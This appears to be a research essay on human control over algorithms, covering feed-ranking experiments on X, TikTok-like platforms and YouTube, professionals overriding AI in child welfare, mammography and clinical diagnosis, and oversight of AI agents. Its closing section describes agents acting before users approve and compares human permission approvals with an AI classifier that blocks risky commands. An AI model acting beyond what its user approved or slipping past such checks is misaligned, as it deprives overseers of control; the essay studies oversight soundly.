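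| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
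| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

The changes are in percentage points. All five in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Gauthier and colleagues also combined the questions about policies and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

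About three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a reversal. Judging from the p-value, the true effect of switching off probably lies between −0.03 and 0.06, so a reversal of 0.12 is very unlikely.

The shift in opinions was limited and seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The results cover only one platform in one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

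### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises partly because people keep following accounts that the algorithm led them to. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed had 27% more posts by political activists, 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too.

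The extension data support this. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, people's *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This difference did not exist before the experiment, so in this case the filter changed the fallback channel. The size of the change is very uncertain, though, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had probably started on the ranked feed.

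A few new accounts can greatly change a chronological feed. Suppose a user follows 100 friends who each post once a day. While using the ranked feed, she follows five activists who each post 20 times a day. When she goes back to the chronological feed, half of its posts come from the activists.

It is less clear that these follows explain why people's *opinions* didn't shift back. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had joined the ranked feed earlier, and the researchers don't know what they believed before that. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who don't, for example in how much they want to be in control. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the results held, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

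The follows also look too few to be the whole explanation. For every 1,000 people who switched the algorithm on, about 37 more followed a conservative account, while 74 more lacked a positive view of Zelensky. Some people may have kept an opinion they had formed while using the ranked feed. A better test would put people on that feed for seven weeks, return them all to the chronological feed, and remove the new follows for half of them. If only that half returned to their earlier opinions, the follow list would explain why the effect lasts.

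A user can remove the follows herself, but she has to realise they shape what she sees. Prompting people to remove them may not be enough. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudges did not change the follow networks of people who followed sources of misinformation.

### Switching off the ranking on other platforms

The X result helps interpret an older experiment on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

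The participants in Meta's experiment had been on ranked feeds before, so it tested only what happens when people switch the algorithm off. The result could mean that Meta's algorithms had no political influence, or that switching them off didn't undo the influence they'd already had. Gauthier and colleagues would also have found no political effect on X if they had run only the half of their experiment in which people switched the algorithm off.

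They also point to a 2018 experiment in which people who quit Facebook became less polarised. That fits their explanation, since people who quit stop seeing the accounts they follow. But it fits other explanations just as well, because people who quit also stop seeing everything else on Facebook and have more time for other things.

A much larger experiment casts some doubt on the follow list as a general explanation. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform in India that the paper calls TipTop. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while another 6 million kept theirs. Kalra focused mainly on "toxic" posts, which attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.

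Over a month, people on the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. But a survey found no difference between their political attitudes and other users', and Kalra says it could have detected a gap of about five percentage points. TipTop's users rarely follow each other, so the accounts they already followed can't have kept their attitudes from changing. Either personalisation had never shaped these attitudes much, or the attitudes it shaped lasted without it. Kalra prefers the first explanation and argues that people's tastes are largely fixed.

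Part of the evidence for that view is that people on the random feed were 18% more likely than people on the personalised feed to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra concludes that users sought out posts that the feed no longer readily served them. The people who had previously seen the most toxic posts also cut their overall use of TipTop the most, and reported spending more time on other apps. Their exposure to toxic posts on TipTop fell by almost half, but the survey can't show how much hateful content they saw elsewhere.

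The random feed was also less appealing. Time on the platform fell by 35%, while the number of posts viewed fell by 14%, so people seem to have spent less time on each post. That gives companies a reason not to make such a feed the default. However, these users did not ask for random posts, and someone who chooses an unpersonalised feed might be more willing to put up with dull ones.

Removing the ranking can also expose people to content they might have wanted filtered out. TipTop users who had previously seen very little toxic content saw about 13 toxic posts in a month on the random feed, compared with 10 for similar users on the personalised one. On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed increased the untrustworthy content people saw, though on Facebook it reduced uncivil content.

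### What an unranked feed still depends on

A chronological feed stops the platform's model from ordering posts, but other parts of the system still affect what users see. Moderators and automated filters can remove a post before it appears in either the chronological or the ranked feed. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, some of which the model may have suggested.

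The algorithm also influences what people post. If most of an author's audience uses the ranked feed, she has good reason to write posts that do well there, and readers of the chronological feed see the same posts. In Kalra's experiment, only 1% of users got the random feed. The posts they saw were still ranked for almost everyone else, so creators' incentives hardly changed.

Chronological order has effects of its own, because people pay most attention to whatever is at the top. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) found that users of a chronological feed were four times as likely to "like" the post at the top as one that never got higher than fifth. This favours people who post often or at busy times. Readers may not notice the influence of position. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on a simulated Reddit feed. Posts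 lower down got about 40% less engagement, but participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

Some benefits of an unranked feed may appear only if many people use it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models public debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In a simulation where everyone had a chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. An experiment that switches a few thousand people to a chronological feed can't detect such a change, since nearly everyone around them stays on the ranked feed.

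This is a simulation, though, and it holds fixed what politicians and news outlets posted. They would probably post differently if nobody used a ranked feed, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

### Sliders that do nothing

A user can also stay in the ranked feed and try to adjust it with a slider or a button, but it is often hard to tell whether these controls work. In *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018), people browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to show them more or less popular posts. For some of them, the slider only shuffled the posts. These people were still about one point more satisfied on a seven-point scale than people with no slider, and they easily came up with reasons why mismatched posts fit the setting.

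*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much weaker effect among 762 US adults who browsed a feed for one minute. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points, partly because only 28% of the people who had it used it. Those who did were somewhat more likely to feel in control. Two smaller follow-ups with regular Twitter users also found a small effect.

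Fake controls may therefore fool people less than the first study suggested. But satisfaction was similar in every group, including the one with a working slider, so showing that a control works requires measuring its effect on the feed rather than relying on a company's reports that users are happy with it.

Hsu and colleagues also checked whether the mere presence of a slider made people feel more in control, and found no sign of this among people who didn't touch it. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that an unused exit has value, because people had just a minute with an unfamiliar slider, and an exit can matter without changing how anyone feels.

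### Does "Not interested" work?

In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether user feedback changes what YouTube recommends. They gave 22,722 volunteers a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. For a randomly chosen control group, pressing the button sent nothing to YouTube. For four other groups, it sent one of YouTube's own kinds of feedback. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones each group had rejected.

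Mozilla reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One person rejected a medical horror story about eating raw cookie dough, and YouTube was still recommending similar stories three months later.

Newer tests with simulated users gave much better results. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) found that "Not interested" removed 88% of unwanted recommendations from YouTube's homepage, though nothing tested had much effect on the recommendations shown while a video plays. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of TikTok accounts that had watched many cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching such videos, 16% for copies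 that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked each one "Not Interested". That last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of new accounts with no interest in cooking.

Much of the gap between 11% and 88% is probably due to how the buttons were used. The simulated users pressed them repeatedly and did little else that could suggest an interest in the topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos as they came across them and otherwise watched whatever they liked. The studies also measured different things, and YouTube may have improved the button in the meantime. On this evidence, the button can work, but few people will use it as persistently as the simulated users did.

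Many people don't know these controls exist. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% had not heard of "Not interested". TikTok puts its version in the "Share" menu, where few people would think to look, or behind a long press on the video. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), most platforms say only a few percent of their users actively use such controls.

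Kaplan and colleagues also tested how long the effect lasts by having some accounts reject a topic for 200 videos and then go back to watching it. The team ran this test 15 times, using cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. The topic came back significantly in 11 of 15 runs if the account had only skipped the videos, and in 5 of 15 if it had pressed "Not Interested".

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking will be glad to see recipes again, but someone trying to give up gambling may want her earlier choice to hold even when she watches a betting video in a weak moment. TikTok can't tell these users apart if it relies on what they watch. The experiment can't show how much one lapse matters because the accounts watched every video they detected on the topic.

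### Feeds that users define

Some newer tools let people say what they want and change the feed to match. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts in which users write preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games". An AI model identifies which videos match. Compass then adds or removes videos directly, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm recommends more of what the user asked for.

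Barua and colleagues tested a tool that updates a video feed to match users' preferences with 15 people for ten days. Some used the full version, which asked short questions while they scrolled and updated the feed automatically. The others could write the same kind of preferences but had to remember to revise them and start each update themselves. Users of the full version wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feed, compared with 20.3% for the others. They revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the others hardly ever did.

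The sample was only fifteen people, but the comparison suggests why ordinary controls disappoint. Both groups could change their feeds, but the group that had to take the initiative mostly didn't. Compass provides persistence by repeating the user's choice for her, but much less independence, because a second AI model now decides what counts as a scientific fun fact. If that model misunderstands her, she may never see the videos it removes.

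Changing the ranking may also do more than switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X's ranked feed. The reordering affected how people felt about the other party, which neither of X's own feeds did in the 2023 experiment. The researchers chose that ranking, but a tool like Compass could let a user choose a similar one.

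Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed that others can use alongside the platform's own. One of these, Greenwood and Garg's Paper Skygest, shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, in chronological order. Around 1,000 people used it on an average day between March and September 2025, without payment or advertising. About half the people in one analysis barely came back after the first week, but the rest used it almost as much after 16 weeks as in the second week. One researcher wrote that Paper Skygest made Bluesky useful again after the home feed had "descended into full politics".

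Building a feed takes skill, and most people never do it, but choosing one somebody else built takes a few taps. Paper Skygest's rules are also public and simple enough to check. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three relevant keywords. A user who suspects the feed is missing something can read the rules and work out why, which she can't do with X's or TikTok's ranking.

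Paper Skygest still relies on the follow list, so it can't show a paper that nobody in the user's network has posted about. But many academics on Bluesky moved there from X and had to build a new follow list. That gave them a chance to leave behind accounts that X's algorithm had led them to, unless they looked up the same people again.

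## Do professionals override a wrong AI when they can see the case themselves?

Many professionals who work with AI can see the underlying data themselves, such as a scan, a patient or a family's records. They should therefore find it easier to notice when the AI is wrong than someone scrolling through a feed, who can't see what it leaves out.

The best evidence that professionals can override a wrong AI comes from a software fault at a child-welfare agency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a statistical tool that estimates risk from government records and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory"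 investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

The fault made some of the tool's database queries wrongly return zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

| Cases | Share that workers investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
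| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The first two rows differ, so the workers did not simply follow the score. Also, in cases where an investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

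These comparisons use the tool's corrected score as the standard, and that score could be wrong too. But the results of the investigations support the same conclusion. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, and in 15% of the rest.

The workers did less well with scores that were too high. Below the top band, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones, and they still investigated 57% of the families that the tool had mistakenly labelled mandatory. Many of the errors were small, though, so some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway.

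De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. The workers could look up the county's records themselves, and those records were still correct, so the tool's error didn't affect their check. They had also heard the call, which was not an input to the tool. Finally, they had learned the job before the score existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

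The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers think workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen the inputs, which implies that the workers never discovered it. But workers might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records.

So the workers may have overridden wrong scores without suspecting a fault. This will often happen when someone forms her own view from the call and the records and gives the score only some weight.

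### Radiologists who had the images

Radiologists who read mammograms with AI also have the underlying data, but this has protected them much less. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast imaging. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

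| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is an older result, and the AI was simulated. A real product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and its mistakes might be easier or harder to spot than the ones the researchers planted. Still, even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms the AI got wrong, although they could see the images themselves.

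The call workers may have done better than the radiologists because their tool left the decision to them. A score of 14 doesn't tell a worker what to do, whereas a BI-RADS category is a complete answer that the radiologist can simply accept. The radiologists also had no equivalent of the phone call, since they were looking at the same image the AI had supposedly read.

A newer study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial AI and its real mistakes. The researchers tracked the eyes of 10 readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's July 2026 report on the results, *Incorrect AI suggestions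 influence reader performance on mammography*.

The readers also looked slightly less at these cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, with each fixation lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that this explains the drop in detection, but the changes seem too small to explain so many more missed cancers on their own. The readers probably looked at the right place and judged it harmless, like the people in Manzey and colleagues' experiment who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

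When the AI marked something suspicious on a healthy mammogram, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% without the AI. They may have overridden the AI, which would fit the idea that people find it easier to reject a visible mistake than to notice an omission, or they may have followed it by taking its low suspicion scores as reassurance. The AI displayed a mark whenever the score reached 10 out of 100. On one healthy mammogram the marks scored 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

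Experience seems to help more with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. The study had only nine readers, so this is weak evidence.

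### Doctors with language models

Radiology software typically marks a spot or suggests a category, while a language model can generate an argument for its diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

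Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Those who got the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The advice contained errors in only half of their cases, so if it lowered scores only in those cases, the average drop there was about 28 points. The doctors had every fact about the patient that the model had.

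Adding sources helps, but it also creates a new way to go wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites what it finds. In their experiment, 46 doctors in dermatology first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

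On 48 occasions, a doctor had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The doctor kept the right answer 23 times out of 25 when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when at least one did. Unlike nearly all Google users, these doctors checked the sources, but CORA had chosen them, and a passage can seem to support a wrong answer.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the misleading sources at random. The questions that produced misleading sources may have been harder, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously.

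Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may well help doctors, but it still leaves plenty of room for error. Pesapane gives radiologists this popular advice to keep them from anchoring on the AI's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, all the doctors had committed to an answer beforehand, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers.

Professionals may not recognize that an AI is wrong even after seeing many cases. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that the classification was wrong and all the patients were equally sensitive, but the doctors struggled to learn this.

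In ordinary clinics, doctors and other staff may also ignore an AI that is right. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. For half of them, a language model read their notes as they wrote and showed a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful.

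An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified. Even if all 232 rejections were unjustified, the other 484 unjustified decisions were made in cases where the officers followed the advice at least partly.

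The officers had the patient in the room, so they may sometimes have had good reasons that they didn't write down. Treatment failed about 2% of the time with and without the AI, and the trial found no significant difference. That result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the officers' notes did improve.

Doctors in experiments accepted bad advice, but the officers may have resisted good advice because the officers had seen a real patient and had often already decided what to do. Changing a plan also takes time in a consultation that lasts 11 minutes, whereas the doctors in experiments only had to answer the question. This is a guess, but it suggests that lab studies may exaggerate how readily busy professionals follow an AI.

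### Do overrides improve results?

Overrides improve results only if the person is right more often than the AI *in the cases she overrides*. A doctor who is excellent overall can still make results worse if she overrides the AI mostly when it is right.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 379 times. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right only 33 times.

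When doctors rejected the AI's diagnosis, they were right in 33 cases and wrong in 71. The AI must have been wrong in those 33 cases, so always accepting its diagnosis would have lost 33 correct answers and gained at most 71. Otology professors and senior residents were right in nearly half of their rejections, while junior residents were right in 8 of 48.

Overriding can also cost money. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

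This makes sense if the merchants know things that aren't in the data. A new product has little sales history, so what a merchant has heard from suppliers may be more useful than the tool's estimate. When a part has sold steadily for ten years, the merchant has little to add, and each override risks a mistake. George Mason University suggests that merchants could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm distribute them among the stores. That would use the merchants' knowledge without asking them to second-guess every decision.

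A model can outperform people even when it has less information than they do. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes an earlier experiment at an aluminium retailer, in which each salesperson saw prices from a model trained on his or her own past pricing. The model lacked some of the information the salesperson had, but showing its price raised profit by 11% on the quotes where it appeared. According to the paper, the model's main advantage was its consistency from day to day.

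Another problem is that judges may treat some groups worse than others when they override risk scores. Supporters of pretrial risk scores expected them to reduce the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing research from before 2020, report that the reduction was small or absent, largely because judges differed so much in how often they followed the scores.

In a study they cite, Albright examined bail decisions in Kentucky and found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants widened after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges could override the scores, but some seem to have done so in ways that made decisions less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such pattern among the call workers.

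Judges may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study in which human mistakes had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too long, but were more likely to follow those for violent offences that were too short.

### When a person adds something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives average differences, measured in standard deviations.

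| Person with AI, compared with | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination was less accurate than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, nearly all of which predate today's language models.

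Two tasks from one of those experiments show why it matters whether people or the AI perform better alone. The AI was 73% accurate on both. People classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves.

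In both tasks, people could gain a lot by choosing well between their own answer and the AI's. If their errors and the AI's were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of the birds (0.27 × 0.19) and about 12% of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45), so someone who always chose correctly could reach 95% accuracy on the birds and 88% on the reviews. The people looking at birds got most of the available gain, while the people reading reviews lost some of the accuracy the AI had given them.

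The same calculation is possible for Chanda and colleagues' 736 decisions, this time from the actual counts.

| Whose answer | Correct answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| The doctors after seeing CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA, accepted every time | 644 | 87.5% |
| The right answer whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors would have got 36 more answers right by accepting CORA's answer every time. They did know the answer to 48 questions that CORA got wrong, but they kept only 31 of those answers, and they stuck with a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right. A better model would leave them even less to add. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model, and a version running on GPT-5 scored 93% on a larger set of similar questions.

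An earlier trial with GPT-4 followed the same pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use the model scored 76% and doctors who couldn't scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who couldn't use it.

A person can therefore improve on the model's decision in two situations. She may have information the model lacks, as the call workers did when they listened to a caller. Or she may use the same information but make different mistakes, like the breast-screening readers, who had found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it. In the second situation she also has to recognise whether she or the model is wrong, and most of the gain is lost at that step.

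One way to keep more of what a professional sees for herself is to stop asking her to weigh it against the AI's answer. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that combinations reliably beat both the person and the AI when the two judgments are collected independently and combined statistically. For example, a clinic could record a radiologist's reading before she sees the AI's, and send the scan to a second radiologist whenever the two disagree. A cancer that the first radiologist had noticed would then get another look even if the AI had missed it. But the first radiologist would have less power over the result, since she could no longer settle the disagreement herself.

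Another option is to divide the task so that the person and the AI each do the part they do better. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried this. The average result was positive but not statistically significant.

### Two percentiles of control

People want the power to override even when they use it badly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

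In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much people could adjust the forecasts.

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47% | – |
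| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

An adjustment of two percentiles does little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles, and even less for one that is off by 40. Yet it attracted almost as many people as an adjustment of ten percentiles, and they didn't use all of it. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

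Letting people adjust a model's forecasts within a tight limit gives them almost no power to change the result. It mainly reassures them, which was useful in this case because the model was better than most participants. More of those who could adjust the model used it, so they made smaller errors and earned more. A tight limit also reduces the damage from bad overrides. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made forecasts worse.

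But the participants could not tell from the adjustment whether the model deserved their trust. A company could offer the same two percentiles with a bad model and might win over just as many people. The fake sliders on Twitter feeds raised satisfaction in a similar way, though the percentile adjustments at least did what the researchers said they did. One way to tell control from reassurance is to ask how large an error a person can correct. The call workers could stop an investigation altogether with a supervisor's approval, while the forecasters with two percentiles could correct only errors that hardly mattered.

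### When the recording is gone

All of these professionals could look at the case themselves, but some software deletes the data they would need to do so. The Associated Press report *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, October 2024) describes a tool from Nabla that transcribes and summarises medical appointments. More than 30,000 clinicians were using it, and it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. The tool erased the original audio, which Nabla's chief technology officer said was for "data safety reasons".

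The tool used Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI that sometimes invented text. Computer scientists tested it on more than 13,000 clear audio clips and found 187 cases of invented text, or about one in 70 clips. They judged nearly 40% of these to be harmful or concerning. One transcript included a nonexistent medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note. The clinician had been in the room, so she could check the note against her memory. Memory should be enough to catch a drug that doesn't exist, but it is much less reliable for catching a wrong but plausible dose, or the omission of a symptom the patient mentioned once. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

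These recordings contain some of the most private conversations people have, which is a good reason to delete them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, refused to sign a form that would have let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. A tool could keep the audio until the clinician approves the note, then delete it. The clinician could replay a sentence she wasn't sure about before approving the note, but nobody could use the audio to settle a dispute that came up a month later.

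These are 2024 figures for an older model, and Nabla may have changed its practice since. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but a clinic that deletes every recording can't measure the error rate, so it can't tell whether careful checking is worth a clinician's time. To estimate the rate, the clinic would need to keep only a few hundred recordings from patients who agree, and have someone compare them with the notes.

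## Can a user take over from an AI agent that is already acting?

A clinician can correct an AI-written note before approving it, but an AI agent doesn't always wait for approval. It may change files, send messages and spend money while its user is still reading about the first step.

An agent acts by calling *tools*, functions that each do one thing, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. The model chooses a tool and supplies its inputs, ordinary software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan previews, step confirmations, and controls to interrupt, pause or take over among the practical ways to oversee this process. The user may also be able to undo the agent's actions.

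| Stage | What the user can do | What she needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent plans | Change or reject the plan | A readable plan that the agent then follows |
| It asks permission, or doesn't | Approve or refuse an action | To know what the action will do |
| It acts through tools | Interrupt or take over | A stop that works at once, and a list of what the agent has already done |
| It reports | Check the result and undo it | A log that the model didn't write, and a saved copy of the earlier state |

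*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, lets people take control of the browser and continue by hand. The user then sees the page the agent was on, but that page may not show what the agent has already done. If the agent has sent six of ten replies, for example, the page may show only the seventh.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) counts consecutive human actions as one intervention and records whether the agent acts again afterwards. Suppose an agent has ten replies to send and the user writes the seventh. If the agent sends the last three, she has intervened once and handed back control, but if she writes those too, she has taken over for the rest of the task.

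### How often people approve and interrupt

Much of the data on real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

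The 97% alone doesn't show that people weren't reading, because most of the commands were probably harmless. People also have more reasons to reject a plan, since it can be safe and still not be what they want.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones it judges risky.

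| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Asking the testers as well would have stopped only six more dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers might do better on their own computers. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product, since auto mode became the default on several plans that August.

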